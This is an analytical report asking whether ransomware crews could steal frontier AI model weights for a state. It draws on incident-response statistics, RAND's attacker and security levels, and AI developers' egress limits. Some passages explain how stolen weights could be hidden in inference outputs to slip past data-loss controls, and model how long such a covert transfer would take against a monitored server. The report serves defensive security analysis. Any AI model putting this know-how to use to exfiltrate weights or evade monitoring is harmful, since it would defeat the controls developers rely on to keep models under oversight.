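# Could ransomware crews steal AI model weights for a state? Criminal methods compared with what quiet theft requires

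## Model weights, ransomware crews and the terms of the comparison

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training on enormous amounts of data. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model. Companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the best capability available at the time, mostly keep the weights on guarded servers and sell only the models' output. Ransomware crews are criminal groups that break into organisations and extort them, with or without encrypting their files. The common view is that a government could not get a frontier model by paying or pressuring such a crew. Crews break in fast, copy in bulk and then tell the victim, while stealing weights from a well-defended network seems to need months of hidden access and a slow transfer that nobody notices.

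### Why a copy is worth stealing

The American research organisation RAND set out the argument for guarding weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Producing a set of weights takes computing power, data and a great deal of engineering. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the computing power to run the copy, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. The architecture is a much smaller secret that many more employees know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

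A thief who has the weights can also use the model without the developer's oversight. A company that serves its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask for, refuse some requests and close accounts. It cannot do this when a copy runs on someone else's machines, which is why RAND treats stolen weights as a matter of public safety as well as lost property.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on AI companies' secrets other than model weights, describes research know-how as scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Model weights, by contrast, are a single digital object that can't be passed on in conversation, so a thief has to move the file. The difficulty depends largely on how many bytes must leave, through what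 opening, and in how much time.

### How large the file is

The file size follows from two numbers:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is a single weight, and a common format stores each one in two bytes (16 bits). Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. In that format, the weights would take up 3.6 terabytes (TB), or 2.88 × 10^13 bits.

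This is an outside estimate for a model released in March 2023. Erdil used the speed and price at which companies served their models to guess that the leading ones of late 2024 had shrunk to between 200 and 400 billion parameters, though the smaller figure could be off by a factor of two. Erdil also expected the next generation to be larger than GPT-4.

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, and more recent attempts to estimate them have been unreliable. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts, on the theory that larger models can store more of them. Li fitted the relation between size and score on open models of known size, then used it to estimate the size of closed ones, which put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found a scoring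 rule in the code that contradicted the paper's text, and flagged about nine per cent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. The reanalysis does not present 1.5 trillion as the true figure, and Li agreed in reply that the method cannot yet size closed models reliably.

Open models provide firmer evidence of size. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model online for anyone to download, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the storage as about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version rounds every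 weight more coarsely, which can reduce quality somewhat, and its file is a quarter of the size, a compression ratio of four. These figures are a fair guide to the size of a current model.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Erdil) | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 TB | 0.9 TB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (published) | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |
| GPT-5.5, low estimate (*Sanity checking*) | 1.5 trillion | 3.0 TB | 0.75 TB |
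| GPT-5.5, high estimate (Li) | 9.7 trillion | 19.4 TB | 4.85 TB |

A thief stealing a frontier model must move between one and twenty terabytes, so any estimate of how long the theft takes has to allow for that range. RAND counted the size as an advantage for the defender, because a file this large is easier to monitor and harder to copy unnoticed.

### Who does what in the ransomware trade

A ransomware attack usually involves several parties. An operator builds and maintains the malicious software and usually runs the site where the group publishes stolen files. Affiliates carry out the intrusions with the operator's tools and share the ransom. Many affiliates get their access from an initial access broker, a criminal who gains entry to networks and passes it to others. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), this market, with its ready-made phishing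 kits and ransomware platforms, has significantly lowered the barrier for less skilled criminals.

The division of labour matters because a state client (a government service that asks or pays outsiders to obtain something) would not have to hire a whole crew. It could buy entry from a broker and have its own people do the rest. Asking whether a crew could steal the weights therefore partly means asking which parts of the job are for sale.

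An espionage group is a hacking team that works for a state to collect information over a long period. It breaks in using many of the same methods as ransomware crews. But a crew's income depends on the victim learning of the attack and fearing what comes next, whereas an espionage group does best if the victim never learns of it. RAND reports that most state-level intrusions last for years before discovery, and that many of the national security experts it consulted said the great majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Crews, by contrast, advertise their successes, so the public record used to compare the two underrepresents state attacks.

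States have reason to want model weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that there is a strong incentive to steal unreleased models, and cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that China-related hacking activity rose 150 per cent in 2024. That figure covers hacking in general, so it is little evidence of how often hackers target weights.

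### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

Comparing a ransomware crew with a state service requires a common measure, and later work on weight security borrows one from RAND's 2024 framework. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts: government and industry security specialists, staff of frontier AI companies, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at weights, and sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each has a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can probably stop attackers at that capacity level.

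| Attackers | People and time | Budget | Other means | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but start with access | SL3 |
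| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years | Up to $1 billion | State-level access built over decades | SL5 |

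RAND places cybercrime syndicates at OC3, though its scale rates operations directly and the groups behind them only indirectly. An untargeted or low-priority operation by a capable group counts as OC2. A crew that attacks whatever victims turn up therefore rates as a lesser threat than the same crew paid to spend months on one AI company.

At SL3, a laboratory keeps its weights in a few tightly controlled places, lets staff use them only through software that resists copying, and runs an insider-threat programme. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on output rate, which an intruder cannot remove even by taking control of the software. SL5 requires the weights to be completely isolated from networks except in production use, and in 2024 RAND judged this level out of reach. By the framework's definitions, a laboratory that has actually reached SL3 would probably stop a ransomware crew, but one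 below that level might not.

RAND scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, where 1 means at most a 20 per cent chance that a single operation succeeds and 5 means more than 80 per cent. Syndicates get a 5, the same as the best states, for tricking employees and for widening access once inside. They get a 4 for finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. They score lower than states on other vectors. For direct access to zero-days at scale, syndicates get a 2, standard state operations a 4 and top-priority state operations a 5. In the same order, the scores are 3, 5 and 5 for finding additional, less secure copies of the weights, and 1, 3 and 5 for candidate placement, which means getting one's own person hired by the target.

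These figures represent what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. They assume the victim is an average technology company at SL1, which a frontier laboratory presumably is not. Success means getting one step closer to the weights, and a whole theft may take several such steps. The OC3 column also reports the score of whichever member of that very mixed class is best at each vector, so a score may reflect what a disgruntled senior researcher could do when no outside crew could do as well. These assumptions make the figures overstate a crew's chances. The figures could also understate them, because RAND points out that many attempts raise the odds that one succeeds, and ransomware crews make a great many.

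The list also omits moving several terabytes out of a network unnoticed and staying inside for months beforehand. Its 38 vectors concern ways of reaching the weights. The nine that score 1 for OC3 and higher for at least one class of state operation (RAND's text counts eight) are mostly physical or human, such as armed break-ins, evading guards and planting staff. RAND's table therefore supports the view that crews are good at getting in, but it barely covers the part of the job where they supposedly fail.

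A single scale also fits a hired crew badly. RAND's levels are cumulative, so money, skill, infrastructure and state backing all rise together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), written for judging who might misuse openly released models, separates infrastructure, which is what an attacker controls now, from financial capacity, which is what the attacker can acquire. A crew with a state client may combine OC3 skills with an OC4 budget and perhaps some legal cover. A government can provide the money and legal cover fairly easily, but it is less clear that it can give the crew the habits of an espionage group.

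### The claim under test

The common view is that ransomware crews cannot steal model weights because they are fast and loud, while weight theft is slow and quiet. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition behind the claim about weight theft, which is that defenders can more easily detect and respond to exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the victim's network) when a lot of data moves quickly, while an extremely slow leak may be economically irrelevant to both sides. This intuition is reasonable, but it rests on several assumptions that could fail separately.

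It assumes that the volume is unusual. Whether one to twenty terabytes is a lot depends on how much data crews already steal from their victims and how much legitimate traffic could hide the stolen file. Rinberg and colleagues note that companies serving models must let large volumes of data, often hundreds of gigabytes a day, flow in and out of their data centres.

An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time, is certain to slow theft. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Without such a cap, theft may be quick. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether a model's answers conceal stolen data, which they say would stretch covert exfiltration from minutes and hours to days and years. They present this as a step from SL3 towards SL4. If they are right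 about the starting point, theft is slow only at laboratories that have installed particular defences. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

The need for secrecy is less clear than it first seems. A thief has to stay unnoticed until the last byte is out, but that may not take long, and whether later discovery would harm the thief's plans is a separate question. One case Rinberg and colleagues consider is an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each, finishing before any human can intervene. The attacker would have all the weights even if every alarm went off a minute later.

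The first premise has its own weakness, because what crews usually do is poor evidence of what they can do. A criminal who announces an intrusion within days may lack the skill to stay hidden for months, or may have had no reason to try. Only cases in which criminals did stay hidden can show which explanation is right.

Motive is the remaining point of comparison, and the one a state client changes most. A ransomware crew announces itself because the victim pays. When a government pays instead, an announcement earns the crew nothing and could well cost it the fee. A crew could still try to extort the developer with a stolen model, but it would struggle to run the model. 问舟 observes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running something the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. States can find the data centres to run such a model. For most crews, the weights would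 therefore be worth what a buyer with that hardware, or a frightened developer, would pay for them.

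## How a ransomware intrusion runs and why it ends in the open

Most public knowledge of how ransomware crews work comes from the firms that victims call in afterwards. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations carried out in 2025. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) examines that year's ransomware cases stage by stage. Ransomware made up only 13 per cent of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so Mandiant's overall averages mostly describe other kinds of intruder. None of these records can include an intrusion that nobody noticed, so they are limited evidence about who can stay unnoticed.

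### Entry and handoff

In about a third of the ransomware cases, Sadayappan and colleagues confirmed or suspected that the intruders had exploited a software flaw, usually in a firewall or in the gateway that lets staff connect from home. Where they could identify the route, 21 per cent of the intrusions began with a stolen password. Some crews guess passwords, and one kept returning to the same victim's remote-access accounts for nearly a year before a guess worked. Crews are usually pictured as less patient than this, though waiting outside a network takes little effort and carries even less risk.

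The evidence a defender could see depends on how the intruder got in. Password guessing leaves many failed log-ins, while a stolen password leaves one successful log-in, perhaps from an unusual place. An exploited flaw may leave traces only in the firewall's own logs, which often aren't kept for long. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which draws on 661 cases the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, describes firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and some that kept them for 24 hours.

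Many crews leave the initial break-in to someone else. Mandiant found that 30 per cent of ransomware cases in 2025 started from an earlier compromise by a different group, twice the share of the year before. The median time between the first entry and the handoff to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The 22-second handoff is better evidence of standing partnerships than of fast manual work. The partner who breaks in now installs the crew's preferred software as part of the initial infection, so the crew has access almost at once and can use it whenever it likes. In one case that Help Net Security describes, the crew's first hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the infection. Handoffs of any kind appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations.

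Mandiant sees access partners working directly with particular crews instead of selling on underground markets. A government that wants an entry point may therefore increasingly need a relationship with a broker, or with a crew that already works with one.

The defender's only warning at this stage may be a routine malware alert on one machine, the kind busy staff clear without a second look. Mandiant advises treating the alert as urgent, because an intrusion is far easier to stop at one machine than later.

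### Taking control of the network

Access to one laptop is of little use to the crew without administrator rights, which let it open file servers, turn off security software and eventually run its own programs everywhere. Its main target is the directory server, which holds a company's user accounts and controls what each may do. Sophos found that attackers went after this server a median of 3.4 hours after getting in, 70 per cent faster than a year earlier.

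Ransomware intruders mostly use ordinary tools. In about 85 per cent of the ransomware cases, Sadayappan and colleagues saw intruders move between machines using Windows' standard remote-desktop feature, with accounts they had stolen or created. In about half, the intruders ran freely available network scanners. A defender might notice a new administrator account, one computer suddenly contacting hundreds of others, or antivirus software that has stopped reporting. But administrators also create accounts and scan networks, so each event can look innocent on its own. In Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report*, which covers more than 750 incidents, investigators often found afterwards that the logs had contained the evidence, but it was scattered across systems that nobody had connected.

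Crews make some effort to hide. Sadayappan and colleagues describe intruders who built random pauses into their scripts, gave malicious programs the names of harmless ones and wiped logs. These precautions take fairly little effort, and crews also do much noisier things, such as switching off security tools across a whole company. Still, the crews in these cases usually gained control. This is consistent with RAND's scoring, which rates crime syndicates level with the best states at widening access once inside.

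### Copying the files

Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected data theft in 77 per cent of the 2025 ransomware intrusions, up from 57 per cent in 2024. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, by the extortion-response firm Coveware, reports exfiltration in 76 per cent of its clients' cases in the second quarter of 2026.

Crews look for files whose release would hurt the victim, such as legal, personnel and accounting records. One crew searched for the words "passport" and "cyber insurance", the latter possibly to help it decide how much ransom to demand. Crews then typically compress the files and send them to a cloud storage account, often with synchronising software that companies also use legitimately.

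To a defender, the theft looks like a large upload to a well-known provider, probably outside business hours, when Sophos found that 79 per cent of data theft happened. Data-loss controls, which inspect outgoing data and flag or block what should not leave, can miss the upload if they run in the wrong place. Help Net Security describes intruders who copied the disks of entire virtual servers from the software layer underneath, where the controls running inside those servers could not detect them. An AI company that monitors only the machines where staff work would also miss this kind of copying.

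Victims often fail to notice the copying. Tarre (2026), in *Ransomware victims spot attacks only after data theft*, reports on a survey of more than 1,800 security and IT leaders by ExtraHop, a company that sells network monitoring. Of the ransomware victims, 49 per cent detected the attack only after the data had gone. Some victims may never learn of the theft. In Sophos' survey of 2,158 people at organisations hit by ransomware, *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), only 16 per cent said the attackers had both encrypted and stolen data, far below the shares that investigators report. Some of that gap must come from the different mix of victims. But Sophos' own investigators could confirm theft in only half of their ransomware cases, and blamed missing firewall logs for most of the remaining uncertainty.

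Uploading the victim's data is the stage that most resembles stealing model weights. The crew does it quietly because a victim who notices can cut the connection before the crew has anything to sell.

Published measurements of how soon copying begins vary widely. Palo Alto Networks reports 72 minutes from entry to exfiltration in its fastest cases. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) defines these as the fastest quarter of cases and puts the previous year's figure at 285 minutes. Sophos reports 78.8 hours across all its cases. The two figures are compatible because Sophos's describes the typical intruder rather than the quickest. Neither measures how long the copying itself takes, which matters more for a file of several terabytes.

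### Destroying backups and making the demand

The crew has tried to avoid attention up to this point, but now it seeks it. First it makes sure that the victim cannot recover without paying. Crews delete backups and lock administrators out of their own accounts. Help Net Security describes one case in which intruders wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage. Crews also attack the systems that run virtual servers, because encrypting one storage volume there can disable every server that depends on it. Sadayappan and colleagues saw intruders target these systems in 43 per cent of ransomware cases, against 29 per cent in 2024.

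The attackers then start the encryption. Sophos found that 88 per cent of ransomware ran outside local business hours, when fewer people were around to stop it. By morning the defender finds servers that won't start and a ransom note with instructions.

Some crews extort victims through data theft alone, without encrypting anything. Sadayappan told CyberScoop that such cases had grown from about 2 per cent of financially motivated incidents in 2020 to more than 15 per cent in 2025. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how one crew, Cl0p, runs whole campaigns this way. The victims may see nothing wrong until the extortion message arrives.

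A ransomware crew has to tell the victim about the attack, because nobody pays to unlock or suppress files without knowing that they have been locked or stolen. If the victim refuses to pay, the crew has to convince it, and future victims, that the threat was real. Crews use leak sites for this, mostly naming victims who would not negotiate or pay. In nearly half of the ransomware cases where Sophos confirmed theft, the data was public within 19.5 days.

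The most conspicuous steps therefore come last, and a crew working for a state could stop after copying the data, before the sabotage, encryption and ransom note. Some intrusions already look similar. Sophos classed 12.7 per cent of its cases as data exfiltration, and in 84 per cent of those it could not tie the intrusion to any known group. Its investigators often saw intruders enter quietly, take data and leave without identifying themselves or making contact. Some of these cases may be ordinary extortion, since customers need not tell Sophos about a ransom demand, and in others the crew tried to encrypt the data and failed. But at least some thieves seem content to leave without demanding a ransom and find a use for the data later.

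Even if a crew never announced itself, defenders could still find the new accounts, the scans and the disabled antivirus software from the earlier steps. A crew that expects to reveal itself within the week has little reason to care about traces that take two weeks to piece together, but one stealing for a state might care very much.

### What dwell time measures

Analysts usually measure concealment by dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and the intrusion's detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a clear divergence in pace between criminals, who aim for immediate impact, and espionage groups, who aim for persistence. The median dwell time was 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases and 122 days in its espionage cases. Sophos' overall median was three days.

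| What the clock measures | Time | Whose cases |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to handoff (median, where there was one) | 22 seconds | Mandiant |
| Entry to data theft (fastest quarter) | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
| Entry to first attempt on the directory server (median) | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Start of the attack to data theft | 78.8 hours | Sophos |
| Data theft to detection | 1.9 hours | Sophos |
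| Entry to detection (median, all intruders) | 3 days | Sophos |
| Entry to detection (median, all intruders) | 14 days | Mandiant |

Differences between the victims explain much of the gap between three days and 14. Sophos drew 84 per cent of its cases from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than two-thirds from customers whose networks it already monitored. Mandiant attributes its higher figure largely to espionage cases and to North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities.

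Neither median is specific to ransomware, but the Sophos figures give an upper limit for ransomware cases. Among victims who called Sophos in for incident response, the median dwell time was five days for all cases and six for those without ransomware. The median of a combined group lies between the medians of its parts, so the median for the ransomware cases must have been five days or less.

Ransomware crews may be able to hide for longer than their dwell time of about five days suggests, because dwell time ends when the victim finds out, and the crew often decides when that happens. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers themselves told the victim 44 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent across all its investigations. A crew that could have stayed hidden for 100 days but sent its ransom note on the fourth has a dwell time of four days, the same as a clumsy crew that set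 off an alarm on the fourth day. When a crew announces itself, its dwell time reflects when it chose to do so and is little evidence of its skill.

Crews don't always choose when they are discovered. In the other 56 per cent of ransomware cases, someone else raised the alarm first: the victim's own staff in 41 per cent and an outsider in 15 per cent. Some of those staff may have noticed only when files began to lock, in which case the crew still chose the moment. But in the Sophos survey, 41 per cent of victims said they had stopped the attack before any encryption, so those crews were discovered before they intended. Sophos' investigators suspect that the pressure to outrun defenders leads attackers to make mistakes and create more noise than they would like.

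So crews working at their usual pace often get caught within days, but we can't tell from these figures whether a slower crew could go undetected for months.

### What the Berlin theft implies about volume

On 14 August 2026 the state of Berlin disconnected two ministries from its government network after discovering a breach. *Berlin says it won't pay ransom after hackers steal government data* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a crew called Rhysida later claimed to have taken 5.79 TB, including 46,500 contracts, and put the data up for auction at a starting price of 30 bitcoin, about $2.3 million. Investigators believe the theft took place between 7 and 12 August. The case is unusually useful because it provides both a claimed volume and an estimated period for the theft.

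Taking the period as five days, the average rate follows directly:

5.79 TB ÷ 432,000 seconds ≈ 13.4 megabytes per second

That is roughly 107 megabits per second, about a tenth of the capacity of a one-gigabit office connection. At this speed, a thief would need 3.1 days to move GPT-4's weights, which are an estimated 3.6 TB.

Berlin has confirmed that hackers stole data and demanded money. It has not confirmed the volume, or that Rhysida was responsible. Crews have an obvious incentive to inflate their hauls, and Sadayappan and colleagues have seen several instances of groups fabricating or exaggerating claims. It is therefore worth asking what happens if the true figure was only a tenth of the claim, or 0.58 TB:

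| File to move | At the claimed Berlin rate | At a tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 at 4 bits, 0.9 TB | 19 hours | 8 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, 1.4 TB | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| GPT-4 at 16 bits, 3.6 TB | 3.1 days | 31 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits, 5.6 TB | 4.8 days | 48 days |
| GPT-5.5 at 16 bits (high estimate), 19.4 TB | 17 days | 168 days |

If the claim is even roughly true, a frontier model's size alone would not stop a crew from stealing it. A crew would have moved more data than the full published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro out of a government network, and finished two days before anyone disconnected the affected systems. Even at a tenth of that speed, it could take a compressed copy of the model in less than two weeks. The speed is an average for one victim's network, and a data centre built to serve a model to millions of customers presumably has much faster connections.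 However, a single unverified case is weak evidence for a general claim. Zscaler's *Ransomware Leverage is Growing by the Terabyte* presents terabyte-scale theft as one of the main developments of 2026, but Zscaler sells products meant to prevent it.

Thieves copying a large volume of data may be detected before they finish. In Sophos' cases, detection came 1.87 hours after the data theft. If those hours are counted from the start of copying, a thief working at the Berlin rate would copy about 90 gigabytes before detection, or 2.5 per cent of GPT-4's 3.6 TB. Copying all of it in that time would require 535 megabytes per second, 40 times the Berlin rate.

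The 1.87-hour figure has the same flaw as dwell time. Crews often encrypt soon after they finish copying, and many victims detect the intrusion only because of the encryption. In those cases, the 1.87 hours is how long the crew waited between copying and encrypting. A thief who never encrypted anything might have days, as whoever robbed Berlin apparently had, or only minutes at a laboratory that watches its outgoing traffic closely.

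### Why speed pays

Ransoms explain much of the hurry, but they vary so much that averages can mislead. Coveware put the average payment in the second quarter of 2026 at $1,880,612, up 176 per cent on the previous quarter, while the median halved to $150,000. A few very large payments pulled the average up. The typical crew that got paid had a much smaller sum to split with the operator and whoever supplied the access.

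In the Sophos survey, which asked victims about the previous twelve months, the median payment was $769,000 and the median demand was $698,000. The median payment is higher because the two figures come from different groups, with far more victims reporting a demand than a payment. Among the 507 victims that disclosed both, the median payment was 90 per cent of the demand. Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, whereas Coveware also counts very small firms, which probably explains some of the gap between their medians.

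Ransom demands rise with the victim's revenue. Sophos found median demands of $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. The overall median demand has fallen by 65 per cent in two years, but it has risen at large companies. A further Sophos study put the median enterprise demand at $2 million, nearly double the previous figure (Pogorelec, 2026, *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million*).

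Most victims refuse to pay when a crew steals their data without encrypting it. Coveware's clients paid in only 15 per cent of such cases, a historic low, whereas 48 per cent of the organisations in the Sophos survey whose data was encrypted paid. One reason is that victims have little assurance that a crew will delete the data as promised. When police took down the crew LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept files it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a crew called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate criminal group was then found to have the victims' names and samples of the data.

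Multiplying the 15 per cent payment rate by Coveware's average payment suggests that a theft-only intrusion brings in about $280,000 per victim. Using the median payment instead gives a more modest $22,500. Both figures mix theft with encryption cases, so they are only a rough indication of scale. With returns like these, many crews do better by moving on to the next victim than by staying hidden in the last one's network. The number of victims named on leak sites rose by almost 50 per cent in 2025, and Sadayappan and colleagues see crews turning towards smaller organisations.

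Each extra day inside also carries a risk. Suppose an attack takes three days and defenders stop 41 per cent of attacks before encryption, as the Sophos survey found. If the danger is the same every day, the crew has about a 16 per cent chance of losing its access on any given day:

1 − 0.59^(1/3) ≈ 0.16

At that rate only one crew in 200 would last a month. The true daily risk is probably lower, because the 41 per cent includes attacks that defenders blocked at the outset. The risk also depends heavily on behaviour. Espionage groups stay inside networks for a median of 122 days, which would be nearly impossible if presence alone were this dangerous. For a crew using the usual ransomware methods, however, a second week adds a lot of risk and very little money.

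Some criminals have found that careful targeting pays better. The jump in Coveware's average came largely from a group called Silent Ransom, which steals files from prominent law firms and threatens to publish them. Its members phone staff while posing as IT support, and in some recent cases they have walked into offices and persuaded employees to let them use a computer. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) predicts that a majority of America's hundred largest law firms will be affected before such campaigns wind down. RAND's experts gave syndicates their lowest scores on physical and human methods, and a law office is a much easier target than a guarded data centre, but Silent Ransom is using in-person methods that people tend to expect only from states.

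Even Silent Ransom can profit from stealing only part of the data it was after. If a defender cuts the connection after the first hundred gigabytes, the crew may already hold enough embarrassing documents to make a demand. The same interruption would leave someone stealing a frontier model with a few per cent of its weights, too few to run the model. How long that thief must stay connected depends on how much data the victim's network lets out.

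## How limits on outgoing data change the time a theft takes

Ordinary office networks put little restriction on outgoing data. Staff upload large files all day, and an intruder who can send data out can use the spare capacity. The Berlin thieves could plausibly have averaged more than a terabyte a day this way. An AI company that expects someone to try to steal its weights can make the same transfer take months or years by limiting outgoing data. The delay depends on how much data its customers need to receive and how much a thief can shrink the file first.

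### Inspecting, capping and checking what leaves

Some data-loss controls search outgoing data for card numbers, confidentiality markings or an exact match with a protected file. Others monitor traffic for signs such as a message in the wrong format for its service, or a machine suddenly sending far more data than usual. Content searches work poorly on compressed or encrypted files, which no longer resemble the originals. Monitoring volume avoids that problem but causes many false alarms on an office network, because a marketing team uploading video looks much like a crew uploading the contents of a file server.

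An egress limit applies to every byte regardless of content, so a thief can get more of the file out by shrinking it but not by disguising it. The main weakness is that the company must set the limit high enough for its own business, and a thief may be able to use part of that allowance.

A thief who controls an inference server, a machine that holds a model's weights and produces its answers, could hide fragments of the weights in answers to fake customers. Data-loss controls might mistake these for ordinary text, and a limit on outgoing data would let them out at the normal rate. Output verification guards against this by having a separate, trusted machine check that the model would have given each answer.

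### Why weights are easier to guard than documents

A company keeps documents on laptops, file servers and cloud accounts, and its staff send them to outsiders as part of their jobs, so it can't block all documents from leaving. Model weights rarely need to move except from where the company trains the model to the servers that run it. The company can therefore block nearly all other transfers of weights. For example, the February 2026 Risk Report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists technical controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

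The size of the weights also helps the defender, as RAND pointed out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) adds that inference servers are unusually predictable, because they only take in customers' requests and return answers in a consistent format. Fairly simple checks can therefore spot a connection that doesn't belong. However, the workload rises and falls a great deal, which could give an intruder's activity some cover.

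These advantages apply only to copies the company keeps inside the protected zone. The weights must be readable in memory wherever the model runs, and developers run their models in many places. A thief who found a forgotten copy on a research machine with no limit on outgoing data would avoid most of the difficulty.

### What Anthropic says about its own limits

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. In its announcement, the company called the limits preliminary and more specific to weight theft than the rest of its more than 100 security controls. Security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic expected to lower the caps over time, until even a thief who had badly compromised its other systems would struggle to get the weights out before somebody noticed.

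According to the full report Anthropic published alongside the announcement, setting the limits forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. This seems important because a company can't limit data flows it doesn't know about.

The same report lists the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, including criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, corporate espionage teams, basic insiders, and state-sponsored groups when their attacks are untargeted. The list excludes nation-state attackers, the most advanced hacking groups, sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. A policy revision earlier that month had widened the insider exclusion, which previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

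In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy behind these promises. It dropped the fixed lists of controls for each safety level, which it had found too rigid, but kept the ASL-3 protections and much the same division between attackers in and out of scope. The February Risk Report still puts most non-state attackers in scope, including cybercriminal groups. It excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attack chains from zero-days. The report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", which fits outside estimates of file size, and claims only that the egress limits make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect.

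A ransomware crew acting for itself is the kind of attacker that Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop. If a government pays the same crew to target Anthropic, the operation looks like a state-sponsored programme, which is outside the standard's scope. The crew is no more skilled, and the egress limit still applies to it. But the government might also supply zero-days or a compromised employee, and Anthropic does not promise protection against those advantages.

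The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous capabilities, such as helping a well-resourced team develop novel biological weapons, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing so alone. The 2026 rewrite therefore broadly kept the company's commitment to protect against ordinary criminals and added no firm commitment to protect against states.

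Anthropic still listed egress limits among its controls in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document. In that document, the company acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet keep out nation-state attackers with new zero-day chains. It also redacted caveats on six of its ten listed controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps. The public documents don't give the size of the cap either, which means they have to assume numbers to model what such a limit could achieve.

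### How long a hidden transfer would take

Brown and colleagues built a simple model of the theft. Their thief has already broken into an inference server and can read the weights, but must send them out hidden in answers to accounts that the thief controls. The server's connection is just large enough for its normal traffic, and the defender checks that everything leaving has the expected format. The formulas are:

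days = size ÷ (compression ratio × usable hidden output per day)

chance of success = (1 − p)^days

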